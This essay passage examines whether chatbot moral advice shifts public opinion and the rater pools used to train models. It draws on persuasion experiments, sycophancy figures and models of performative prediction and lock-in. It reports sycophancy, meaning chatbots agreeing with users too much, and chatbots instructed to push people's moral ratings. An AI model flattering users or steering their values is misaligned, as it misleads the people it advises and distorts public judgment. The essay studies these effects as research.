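The similarity between human and AI advice also affects how to interpret t, because without AI, many people would have asked a friend or a priest. So t is the effect of the chatbot's advice minus the effect of the advice it replaced. If a woman's chatbot and her sister would both have told her to go along with her father's false belief, the chatbot has caused no drift, however persuasive it was.

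### Do the changes last?

A change in moral views would matter little for training data if it faded within a few days. Two 2026 experiments followed people for about two weeks after they talked to a chatbot.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules (deontology) and the other from overall consequences (utilitarianism). In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

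In half of the dilemmas, harming someone led to a better outcome overall, so following a rule against harm and choosing the best outcome led to different answers. In the other half, the harm did too little good to be worth it, so both approaches led to the same answer. Lyu and colleagues compared the two sets of answers to score each person separately on rejecting harm on principle and on judging by outcomes.

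Each chatbot raised the score it was designed to raise and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule score and 0.98 on the outcome score. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, about 40% and 25% smaller, although Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight.

These results can be roughly converted into the percentages used in the formula for bias and drift. If people's views follow a bell curve and 40% of them approve of something, a shift of 0.53 standard deviations in favour would raise approval to about 61%. That rise is close to the 20-point effect in the invented examples. But if the gap on the rule score kept shrinking at the same rate, it would be about 0.11 after eight weeks, and approval would be about 44%. Nobody has followed people for long enough to know whether it does. The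 fading might matter less in practice, because people who use chatbots tend to go back to them.

The second study had 274 American participants and, unlike the first, included a group that talked to no chatbot. Compared with that group, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on rules and 0.75 lower on outcomes. The outcome-based chatbot raised the outcome score by 0.67 standard deviations. Wolff found that advice to judge by outcomes had little effect, perhaps because those participants received a piece of advice, while Lyu's argued back and forth with a chatbot over 20 dilemmas.

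Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies that no chatbot had discussed with them, on subjects such as abortion, euthanasia and compulsory vaccination. Lyu and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule scores, and higher rule scores went with less willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect on any of them. This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because the researchers could assign the chatbots at random but not the rule scores, so people with high scores might differ in other ways that explain their ratings. A chatbot could also have a separate effect on policy views that offsets this one.

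Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people through online advertisements and emails at the University of Hong Kong for *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. The participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. They then discussed four of the acts with a persuasive chatbot and four with a neutral one that avoided moral topics. Forty-seven participants returned about two weeks later.

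The persuasive chatbot had instructions to push every rating towards the middle of the scale, so it argued for leniency when someone had rated an act above 5 and for strictness when they had rated it below 5. Among the 47 people who returned, the average rating of harshly judged acts fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation, and to 6.8 at the follow-up. For the 26 people who had also judged some acts mildly, the average rating of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

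Teng and colleagues emphasise that the effects grew over the two weeks, but the averages moved only a little further, and the extra movement was not statistically significant in either direction. It is safer to conclude that the effects hadn't noticeably faded. How severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers also changed somewhat, but with no consistent pattern. Overall, punishment ratings shifted slightly after the conversation, and the shift had disappeared by the follow-up. The exception was when the chatbot had argued for strictness, where ratings rose only at the follow-up.

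Ratings near the ends of a scale often move back towards the middle when researchers ask again, even without advice. The ratings under the neutral chatbot averaged about 5.5, so a fall in the high ones and a rise in the low ones could have cancelled out in the average. Teng and colleagues say that their additional analyses rule this out. If they are right, the experiment shows a kind of drift that would barely show up in an overall average. Among the 26 people, the gap between the ratings of acts they judged mildly and acts they judged harshly fell from 4.3 points to 2.3, so they distinguished less between minor and serious wrongs.

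### What about ordinary advice?

Both follow-up experiments used chatbots that the researchers had instructed to push people one way. They show what a chatbot can do when set up to persuade, but most people's chatbots don't have such instructions. The conversations were also unusually intensive. Lyu's participants in the first study had about 49 exchanges each, all about moral dilemmas, while most real users give a chatbot one or two quick tasks on their busiest day.

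No study seems to have measured how much ordinary, undirected moral advice changes people's views over weeks or months. Krügel and colleagues came closest, because they used answers that ChatGPT gave without being told to take a side. But each participant read only one answer, which the researchers had picked because it argued clearly for one side, and could not reply to it.

Ordinary chatbots may often influence users differently, by agreeing with them, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Anthropic's study of personal guidance, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of such conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The company produced these figures itself, using an automatic classifier. Anthropic also says that a later model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor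 when giving guidance on relationships. In the Elon poll, according to Newsday, over a third of the people who regularly used AI for personal and emotional chats said that chatbots agreed with them too much.

If a chatbot agreed both with people who approve of comforting lies and with people who disapprove, the split between them would not change. Each side might become more confident, which could matter a lot for public debate, but t in the formula would be close to zero. Most personal guidance isn't sycophantic by Anthropic's measure, so this applies to only some advice, but it is still a reason to expect ordinary advice to move the average less than the experiments suggest.

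So t for a typical chatbot user is probably well below 20 points on most questions and may be close to zero on some. It could be larger on questions where the major chatbots all give the same answer and people don't already have a firm view.

### Bias or drift in a half-exposed public?

The part of the bias that comes from exposure is (R − P)t, and the drift is Pt. Because t cancels out when the two are compared, this part of the bias is larger than the drift only if R is more than twice P. In the AIMS comparison, R was 64% and P was 29%, so R was slightly more than twice P. If exposure had moved people by 10 points, it would have produced 3.5 points of bias and 2.9 points of drift.

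Since then the public has been catching up. If any chatbot use counted as exposure, P would be 49%, and R would have to be above 98% for the sampling bias to be larger than the change in the public. If only taking personal queries to chatbots counted, P would be 27% and R would have to be above 54%, which seems quite possible for people who do paid tasks online. Without a figure for how many people ask chatbots for moral advice, nobody can say whether the bias or the change is larger nationally.

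The answer also depends on age. The table uses Pew's figures for chatbot use as P. It assumes that 80% of the raters are exposed, that exposure moves people by 10 points, and that the raters and the public don't differ in any other way.

| Group the raters stand for | Use chatbots | Sampling bias (points) | Drift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults under 30 | 66% | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% | 1.9 | 6.1 |
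| Aged 50–64 | 42% | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| All adults | 49% | 3.1 | 4.9 |

On these assumptions, the same raters' views would be close to those of people under 30, whose views have also shifted, and much further from those of people over 65, whose views mostly haven't. Recruiting more older people who don't use chatbots would correct much of the gap with the over-65s, but it wouldn't address the shift in younger people's views.

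Present evidence supports sampling bias better than a changed public, mainly because researchers have observed sampling bias directly. When they asked a pool of paid online participants and a national sample the same questions, the two groups gave different answers. There is much less evidence that raters are unrepresentative *because* they talk to chatbots. In the one comparison that tested this, experience with AI explained little of most of the gaps, and people who sign up for paid studies seem to differ from the public for other reasons.

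Drift is so far an inference from adoption figures and short experiments. Some drift is likely, particularly among younger adults, because many of them use chatbots and the experiments show that a chatbot can change moral judgments for at least two weeks. Its size is much less certain. With 49% of adults using chatbots, direct exposure can't have moved the public's average by more than about half of t. If t were 20 points, the limit would be just under 10 points. If ordinary advice moves people by only 4 points, the limit would be about 2, which is within the margin of error of most polls.

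## How could anyone show that a whole public has moved because of AI?

A company that suspects its raters of misrepresenting the public can ask both groups the same question. This will reveal sampling bias but not drift, because both figures include the public's shift, which cancels out when the company subtracts one from the other. If 58% of raters and 57% of the public give a particular answer, the gap is 1 point whether the public moved to 57% or was always there.

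Medical researchers can run into the same problem. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, comparing people with and without lung cancer would suggest that the disease was genetic. Everyone would have the same exposure, so the comparison could only reveal who was more susceptible. He gave a real example from Scotland, where everyone's water is soft. Researchers saw no link between soft water and deaths from heart disease until they looked beyond Scotland to parts of Britain with harder water.

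In the same way, if every adult had taken similar moral advice from chatbots, comparing individuals would show who is easily persuaded, but not how far AI had moved the whole public.

Even when exposure does vary, it can be a major cause and still explain little of the difference between individuals. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* cites a study of British civil servants in which age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in lung cancer deaths, yet 95% of those deaths were among smokers. So AI may have had a large effect on the country even though experience with AI explained little of the gap between Prolific users and other Americans in the AIMS survey.

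Rose's solution was to compare whole populations with each other, or the same population at different times. These comparisons can detect drift, but every other difference between the two places or dates also affects the results.

### Has the public changed its mind, or only its answers?

People often answer the same question differently without having changed their minds. In their study of who should get a kidney, Keswani and colleagues measured two kinds of inconsistency. One, response instability, is how often someone departs from their usual answer to a repeated case. A participant who saw the same two patients six times and chose patient A five times had an instability of one in six, or about 17%. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the case.

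Model instability is a change in the rule a person seems to follow. In each session, participants made 60 choices between patients who differed in eight features, such as drinking, number of dependent children and time on the waiting list. The researchers used each session's choices to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. They checked how often the estimates from different sessions would lead to the same choice of patient, after allowing for chance. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew.

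Unstable answers and unstable weights don't always occur in the same person. Someone who finds a case almost evenly balanced may keep switching sides while giving each feature the same weight. When the researchers divided the 404 participants at the median on each measure, 55 had relatively unstable answers but stable weights, and 49 had the reverse.

These measures don't explain why anyone changed. Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

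The researchers gave nobody AI advice, so the study shows roughly how much answers vary without it. If a survey firm finds that 15% of people have changed their answers since last month, the public as a whole may not have moved, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

Careless answers don't always cancel out, though. If 40% of people truly approve but everyone has a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer, the survey will record 41%. If people become more distracted and the chance of a wrong answer rises to 20%, it will record 44%, although nobody has changed their mind.

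A new answer should count as someone's view only if it lasts. The change in punishment ratings in Teng and colleagues' experiment failed this test because it disappeared within two weeks. The answer should also survive rewording. If approval rises when a survey asks about "comforting" a man with dementia but not when it asks about "misleading" him, people may have picked up a phrase rather than a view. Finally, people should give the same answer without AI at hand. Otherwise, the survey may be recording the chatbot's opinion.

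These tests are harder to apply to people who use chatbots every day. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that conversations with three commercial AI models temporarily shifted people's priorities towards themselves and away from others. If an effect like this lasts a day and people talk to a chatbot daily, it will show up in every survey, even though it would disappear if they stopped. To tell whether people hold the view themselves, researchers would need them to go without AI for weeks, because an hour without a phone wouldn't be enough.

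### What else could have changed the public's views?

Some surveys have asked the same moral questions for decades. The General Social Survey has followed American attitudes since 1972, and the World Values Survey covers many countries. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the World Values Survey's seventh round to calculate each country's average view on 19 moral issues.

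If AI had moved approval by 17 points on one of these long-running questions, the change would be hard to miss, but a 2-point change could easily go unnoticed. A Pew survey of 5,119 adults has a margin of error of 1.6 points, so the margin for the change between two such surveys is about 2.3 points.

Survey methods also change. Pew ran its American Trends Panel entirely online from October 2016 to June 2024, but conducted some of its February 2026 interviews by telephone, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026). People may be less willing to admit to an unpopular moral view when speaking to an interviewer. So even if the questions are identical, some of the difference between a 2022 result and a 2026 result could come from the use of telephone interviews.

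Once researchers have ruled out such causes, they still need to know whether individuals changed their minds or the population came to include different people. Suppose that over five years, 8% of adults die and the same number of young people turn 18. If 30% of those who died approved of comforting lies and 70% of the new adults do, approval rises by 3.2 points without anyone changing their mind.

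Generational replacement matters because adults seem to change their views slowly. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) studied 183 GSS questions that the same people had answered three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They compared two explanations for changed answers. People might update their views and keep the new ones, or they might have settled views and occasionally give an untypical answer before returning to their usual one.

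Their example about abortion after rape shows how a third interview helps. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had settled views, one of their two answers must have been atypical, so about half of them, or 129, should have repeated their second answer at the third interview. In fact, 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change. With only two interviews, all 257 could have been counted as having changed their minds.

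About 40% of the 183 questions showed no evidence of lasting change. On most of the others, fewer than 1% of people seemed to have changed their views for good over two years, and no question showed lasting change in more than 5%.

A later study, Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), followed people for longer and found more change. It analysed 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries and concluded that adults keep changing. But the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years, according to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues. If everyone moved by that much in the same direction, 40% approval would rise to about 43% in a decade. By this standard, a lasting 17-point shift within a few years of ChatGPT's release would be unusually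 large.

Showing this wouldn't be impossible. American opinion has changed a lot on gay marriage and marijuana. Kiley and Vaisey found that many individuals had changed their minds about gay marriage, which was constantly in the news, while support for legalising marijuana had grown mainly because younger generations replaced older ones.

Researchers who subtract generational replacement to isolate AI's effect could remove much of that effect. Kiley and Vaisey found that views on many subjects, including gender and race, seem mostly settled by 18, the youngest age the GSS covers. If chatbots influence people mainly in their teens, the effect will reach the adult population as those teenagers grow up, and will look exactly like generational replacement. Researchers would need to interview people under 18 to find it.

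Events can produce lasting change too, and sometimes they change what a question refers to. The GSS question with the strongest sign of updating asked about confidence in the leaders of the federal executive branch. The wording stayed the same, but a new president took office between the 2008 and 2010 interviews, so people were judging a different administration. This problem is probably worse for questions about AI, because the chatbots people had in mind in 2022 were much less capable than today's.

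### Has anyone found a moral shift caused by AI?

No study published by October 2026 seems to have shown that AI has changed a whole population's moral views. The closest research is about word use. Some words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", suddenly became more common in about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks after ChatGPT's release. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an analysis that uses a synthetic control to attribute the rise to ChatGPT. A synthetic control is a weighted combination of data series that the suspected cause should not have affected, with the weights chosen so that the combination matches the affected series before the cause appears. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect.

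Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) are more cautious about a similar finding. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, they examined 22.1 million words of unscripted speech from science and technology podcasts and found that words associated with AI had become more common. They left open whether AI had caused this or the language was changing anyway.

*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) looked for changes in the direction or speed of existing trends in more than 600,000 scientific abstracts. It found that the words were getting longer and the abstracts harder to read, but its design could not show that AI was responsible. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found a similar break in the punctuation of nearly 150,000 press releases from the US Congress, but only in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Offices may have waited until the models were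 good enough for routine work, but if we allow for delays this long, almost any change since 2022 could look like an effect of AI.

Moral views are harder to study in this way. Recordings and press releases accumulate daily without anyone running a survey, and the word "delve" in them is a recognisable trace of ChatGPT. But someone who approves of comforting lies could have reached that view through a chatbot, a nurse or a sick parent, and would give the same survey answer in each case.

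### Can researchers follow individuals?

One approach uses a panel that began before chatbots were available. Researchers compare how much the views of people who later took AI advice changed with how much everyone else's changed over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any gap that already existed between the groups. If approval rose from 45% to 58% among users and from 38% to 43% among non-users, the estimated effect is 13 − 5, or 8 points.

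A single survey can't show that AI has changed a whole public's views. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), which studied Americans' attitudes to AI, makes the general point that such data can't show whether using AI shapes people's attitudes or their attitudes lead them to use AI.

Even with a panel, researchers must assume that chatbot users and non-users would have changed their views by the same amount without AI, and there is some reason to doubt this. Edelmann and colleagues found that Americans with college degrees change their views less than those without. If graduates are also more likely to use chatbots, the two groups would have changed by different amounts even without AI.

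Comparing people by how much they choose to use a chatbot can also mislead. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. The kind of conversation made no overall difference to outcomes such as emotional dependence. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, perhaps because people who were already struggling used it more. Heavy users might similarly have unusual moral views for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's advice.

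Taking part in a panel can also change people's views, a problem called panel conditioning. Someone who answers a question about dementia every year may start to think about it, read about it, or even ask a chatbot. Her view may then change because of the survey, which people outside the panel never took. The participants in Keswani and colleagues' study who relied on fewer features over time may be an example, although fatigue could also be the cause. People also drop out of panels, and those who stay may not be typical. Of the 1,410 people who took part in that study, only 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

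Researchers can check for conditioning and dropout by putting the same question to new recruits. If 55% of long-standing members approve but only 51% of new recruits do, about 4 points of the panel's result may come from conditioning or dropout. The GSS panels that Kiley and Vaisey used allow this kind of check because they overlapped, so that in 2010 one group was giving its third interview, another its second and another its first. Conditioning biases a difference-in-differences estimate less if it affects chatbot users and non-users equally, but it may affect them differently because users can easily ask a chatbot about a survey question.

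People who choose to use AI may already differ from those who don't, and random assignment deals with this problem. Researchers could invite a random half of a panel to discuss moral questions with a chatbot, and later compare everyone in the two halves. Suppose the invitation raises the share who take such advice from 50% to 70%, and approval ends up 2 points higher in the invited half. If the invitation affected views only by getting people to take advice, the 2 points come from the extra 20%, whose approval must have risen by 10 points on average. This result applies only to people who took advice because they were invited, and those who would never accept an invitation might respond differently.

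The AEA RCT Registry's *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* describes a randomised trial with a similar structure. Researchers survey members of an online panel in France, randomly assign half of them to a treatment group, and ask everyone the same questions four weeks later. A trial of moral views would need to run much longer to show whether a change persists.

Researchers could also pay a random half of chatbot users to stop for several months. If their views moved back towards the baseline, that would be good evidence that AI had shifted them. If their views stayed the same, the result would be hard to interpret, because AI might have had no effect or a permanent one.

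### What if advice reaches people who never asked for it?

All these comparisons between individuals assume that unexposed people are still at the baseline. Spillover makes this false, because a man who has never used a chatbot may still hear its arguments from his daughter, his doctor or a newspaper column. The podcast evidence is compatible with spillover, since speakers could have picked up words that ChatGPT uses unusually often from other people as well as from ChatGPT itself.

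Suppose 40% of people would have approved of comforting lies without AI. Now 85% of the public has taken AI advice, and 60% of those people approve. Among the other 15%, approval has risen to 48% because of what they have heard from people around them. Overall approval is therefore

0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 48 = 58.2%

The true drift is 58.2 − 40, or 18.2 points. But a researcher who compares exposed and unexposed people finds a difference of only 12 points. Multiplying this by the 85% who are exposed gives an estimated drift of 10.2 points. This is 8 points too low because the researcher has mistaken the 8-point rise among unexposed people for part of the baseline.

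Even a perfect randomised experiment within this society could produce the same error, because people assigned to avoid chatbots would still talk to everyone else. The error grows as AI's arguments spread more effectively. If unexposed people had also reached 60%, there would be no difference between the groups despite a drift of 20 points. This is Rose's problem again, because everyone now has the same exposure to the argument, including people who have never used the product.

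### Can researchers compare places or dates instead?

A comparison between whole populations can include spillover. If a similar country without AI had stayed at 40%, the two national averages would differ by the full 18.2 points. Marmot makes the same argument about dirty water. Comparing children within one village may show that boiling water helps, but comparing villages with and without a clean supply shows the effect of the supply itself.

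The best opportunities to show that AI has moved a public come when people in different places get access to it at different times, for reasons unrelated to their moral views. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 created one. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass the ban rose. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used the ban to study how AI affects open-source programmers' work.

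Programming output can drop overnight, but moral views probably can't change that fast, so a short AI ban that many people evade would reveal little about whether AI shifts those views. Researchers would need to compare places whose access to AI differed for years. They would also have to assume that the places would otherwise have changed in the same way, and that the AI's advice didn't spread between them through films, news or relatives.

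Few large populations now lack chatbots, so researchers would mostly compare places where many people use them with places where few do. Those places also differ in age, wealth and much else. Marmot also mentions a traditional objection to such comparisons, the ecological fallacy. Views in a town with many chatbot users may have changed even though the users' own views have not. Surveying individuals in each town would reveal this, though it might still be hard to tell spillover from an unrelated cause.

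The remaining option is to compare today's public with answers that people gave before chatbots existed. In 2013, Pew asked people in 39 countries about eight moral topics. If researchers repeated those questions with the same wording and methods, they could measure how far each country had moved, including any spillover. They still couldn't attribute the whole change to AI, because so much else has happened since. The case for AI's influence would be stronger if countries with more chatbot use had departed further from their earlier trends, and if those departures had begun when people there took up chatbots.

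Old written answers are harder to use as evidence of drift. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) compares essays that students on an online course submitted before and after ChatGPT's release. If the moral arguments in such essays changed, the cause could be contamination rather than drift, because students may have pasted in the later essays from a chatbot.

Earlier surveys provide no baseline for questions they didn't ask. If no survey before late 2022 asked about going along with a dementia patient's false belief, researchers can't reliably infer the public's earlier view from people who still avoid chatbots. Researchers could still start panels now in places where few people use chatbots, and measure whether views change as more people there use them.

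## What happens when a model trained on the changed public advises it again?

Suppose a company solves its sampling problem, so that its raters match the public on every question. It retrains its chatbot on their judgments, and the chatbot advises the public. The public's views shift a little, and the next group of raters reports the shifted views accurately. Representative raters don't stop this feedback loop, because they pass on whatever change the last model caused.

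Some invented numbers show how far the public could move. As before, b is the baseline share who approve of going along with a dementia patient's false belief. M is the model's view, meaning the level of approval that its advice pulls people towards. AI's influence, a, runs from 0 if people ignore the advice to 1 if they adopt it entirely. After each round of advice,

public's next view = (1 − a)b + aM

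*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses the same weighted average for forecasts that change the probability of the event they forecast. The loop closes when the company retrains the model on the public. Training rarely copies people's views exactly, so let d be the skew that it adds:

M = public's current view + d

If the baseline (*b*) is 40%, the skew (*d*) is 2 points and the influence (*a*) is 0.5, the first model pulls towards 42% and the public moves to 41%. The next model learns from that public and pulls towards 43%, so the public moves to 41.5%. Each step is half the size of the last, so the public settles at 42%. In general, it settles at *b* + *ad*/(1 − *a*).

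| AI's influence (a) | Shift after 1 round | Shift after 10 rounds | Final shift | Shift after 10 rounds if people forget the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 points | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 11.7 | 18 | 18, and still rising |

A company that compared its model with a perfect survey would find a 2-point gap in every row. The gap depends only on d, so it would be the same whether the public had moved half a point or 18 points.

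Sampling bias makes the loop worse. If the raters are always 1 point above the public, that point adds to d. At an influence of 0.9, it eventually moves the public by another 9 points, so the sampling bias causes population drift.

The last column assumes that people start each round from their latest view, with nothing pulling them back to the baseline. The public then moves by ad every round until it reaches 100%. Adults probably do feel some pull back, since Kiley and Vaisey found that many of them return to settled views. But a teenager who grows up with chatbots has no earlier view to return to, and her parents may already have taken the advice. The loop could therefore be weak within one generation and still build up across several.

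For now, the influence a is probably small. If half of adults use chatbots and the advice moves each of them a tenth of the way towards the model's view, a is 0.05. A skew of 2 points then shifts an anchored public by about 0.1 points. Retraining adds little, because the final shift is 1/(1 − a), or about 1.05, times the first-round shift. If a were 0.9, the final shift would be ten times the first-round shift.

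But the skew could easily be more than 2 points. Sourati and colleagues trace part of it to next-word prediction, which favours common continuations over rare ones and so strengthens the views that dominate the training text and weakens unusual ones. They also cite evidence that later adjustments mostly affect the surface of the text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites research in which training models on human preferences reduced the variety of their concepts, and no model matched the variety of a human population.

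### Can a model be right about the public and still be a bad one to deploy?

Computer scientists call a prediction performative if making it changes the outcome. The main example in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) is a bank that charges a customer a high interest rate because it estimates that the customer is likely to default. The high rate makes default more likely, and the bank's records then seem to confirm its estimate.

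Perdomo and colleagues distinguish performative stability from performative optimality. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the population that results from its own use, so retraining it gives the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each candidate is judged on the population that the candidate's own use would produce. Ordinary retraining can miss a performatively optimal model because it tests every candidate on data from a public that the last model shaped.

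One of their examples, about a biased coin, also applies to moral views. Suppose there are two equal groups, with 60% approval in one and 40% in the other before any model exists. A model then predicts each group's approval, and people partly follow the prediction. For every 10 points the prediction is above or below 50%, the group's approval moves 3 points in that direction.

Repeated retraining settles on predictions of 64.3% and 35.7%, which exactly match the approval rates in the two groups. Predictions of 75% and 25% would be wrong, because approval would then be 67.5% and 32.5%. Yet they would have a lower average squared error for individuals (0.225 against 0.230), since people in more lopsided groups are easier to predict. "Optimal" here means only best for prediction. A company that pursued this optimum would push each group towards unanimity, which is not obviously a moral improvement.

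When people respond only weakly to the model, and the error measure is mathematically well behaved, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable model close to the optimal one. This guarantee can fail when people respond more strongly. For example, if everyone did the opposite of what the model predicted, retraining would alternate between models forever. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the available model with the highest error once in use.

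These results assume that the same model produces the same population whenever the company deploys it. That assumption fits a public with a fixed baseline but not people who forget their baseline, because the same advice would move them further each time.

This process can also have more than one stable outcome. Suppose the baseline is 45%, AI's influence is 0.2, and the company trains its chatbot to give whichever answer most raters prefer. If the chatbot always recommends the comforting lie, M is 100% and approval of the lie rises to 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 100, or 56%. If it always recommends the truth, M is zero and approval falls to 36%. In both cases, most representative raters would prefer the answer the chatbot already gives, so retraining it on their preferences would not change that answer.

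An early sampling error could determine which view the majority ends up holding. If the first raters were unusual and 55% of them preferred the lie, the chatbot would recommend it, and 56% of the public would then come to prefer it. Even if the company then replaced those raters with a perfect sample, most of the new raters would choose the lie.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recalls Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 claim that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that some forecast can still match the outcome it causes. Simon considered election forecasts, according to a later survey also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023). Publishing a forecast may win votes for the leader or the underdog, but there can be a forecast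 that is still correct after voters react to it.

Perdomo proves that it is always possible to find such predictions efficiently, but also that they can be terrible. His standard is calibration, which requires, for example, that 30% of the people to whom a model gives a 30% chance of approving do approve. If people's chance of approving always becomes whatever the model predicts, every prediction is calibrated. Predicting 50% for everyone gives the largest possible error about individuals, while predicting 0% or 100% for everyone gives none. All three resulting publics meet the calibration standard equally well. Requiring low error excludes the divided public, but only because unanimous people are easy to predict, and it doesn't show which of the two unanimous publics has the better moral view.

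### Can the loop lock in a mistake without any skew?

With a fixed baseline and no skew, the public in the first example would stay where it was. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a loop in which chance errors are enough to move people's views. In their model, people are trying to estimate a fact, such as how much distress the truth causes people with dementia.

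Each person gets a new, imperfect observation every round. The chatbot makes no observations and only combines what people believe. Suppose a nurse thinks the distress is severe. The chatbot learns this from her, among others, and later tells her that it is severe. She treats this as independent confirmation, although it is partly her own opinion. She becomes more confident, the chatbot learns from her greater confidence, and the same evidence is counted again every round.

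Whether this ruins the estimate depends on the number of people and on trust. Let N be the number of participants, counting the chatbot as one. Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives each person's stated belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the chatbot's. If

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

the repeated evidence grows faster than new evidence arrives, and the group becomes certain of a false answer. Below the threshold, new observations win out and the group converges on the truth. With 100 people and one chatbot, it is enough for each side to count the other's belief at slightly more than a tenth of its stated certainty.

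Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to discount the views of large groups, so even millions of users need not make lock-in inevitable. A poll of 5 million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. Their model also leaves out conversation between people, and nobody in it learns that the chatbot is repeating their views. The feedback loop would be weaker if the company discounted judgments from people its chatbot had already advised, or if users knew where the advice came from.

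Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. They had 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model, play members of the public with opinions taken from an online debate forum. Another copy played an expert authority whose opinions came entirely from the other 100. On all four topics, which included population decline and the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions converged near one end of the scale. Opinions on Ginsburg moved from about 0.5 to around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

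The simulation is fairly weak evidence about people. Every participant was a copy of the same model with instructions about how much to trust the authority, so their agreement may partly reflect tendencies they shared from the start. The simulation does show that the loop can occur in ordinary language as well as in equations.

A different model shows why it isn't enough to train on groups in the right proportions. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) imagine people who each start with one honest but imperfect estimate and then repeatedly average their views with those of their contacts and of an AI system trained on everyone's current beliefs. The best result is the plain average of the starting estimates, in which everyone counts equally. That benchmark makes some sense for moral views too, even if there is no fact to discover.

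Suppose a majority makes up two-thirds of the public, and people are ten times as likely to be in contact with someone from their own group as with someone from the other. Without AI, the majority's starting views end up with 78% of the influence, more than its 67% share of the public, because its members mostly hear one another. Suppose an AI system then trains on both groups in exact proportion to their size and updates almost instantly. In these equations, if everyone gives its output half the weight each round, the majority's influence falls to 69%, close to its share of the public. But if only the minority uses it, the majority's influence rises to 86%, because minority members absorb the majority's views through the AI system, while the majority takes in almost nothing from it.

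The training data are proportional in both cases, and the outcome depends on who takes the advice. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a more general result for sufficiently segregated groups. If the system updates fast enough, almost every way of weighting the groups fails to improve on having no AI under at least one plausible pattern of contact and use. If it updates more slowly, some weightings improve on having no AI under all of these patterns. Giving the minority extra weight can help when the groups are moderately separate, but it can overcorrect when they mix freely and backfire when they hardly mix.

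### Have real users' ideas become less varied?

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's models over a year. They extracted the concepts people wrote about, sorted them into a tree of related ideas, and measured diversity by how far apart two random concepts tended to be. Most of their tests used the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

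If the loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. It did among people using GPT-4, but on the main measure it rose among people using the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have moved specialised tasks from one model to the other, but concede that this wouldn't explain such a difference on moral and political subjects.

The second test used the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Each new version had learned from more recent human data, so the loop should speed up at each switch. Most other influences on what people write change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend would point to the new version. The trend in the main measure of diversity bent downwards at all three switches. The evidence for the last switch is shaky, because only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant drop and one pointed the other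 way.

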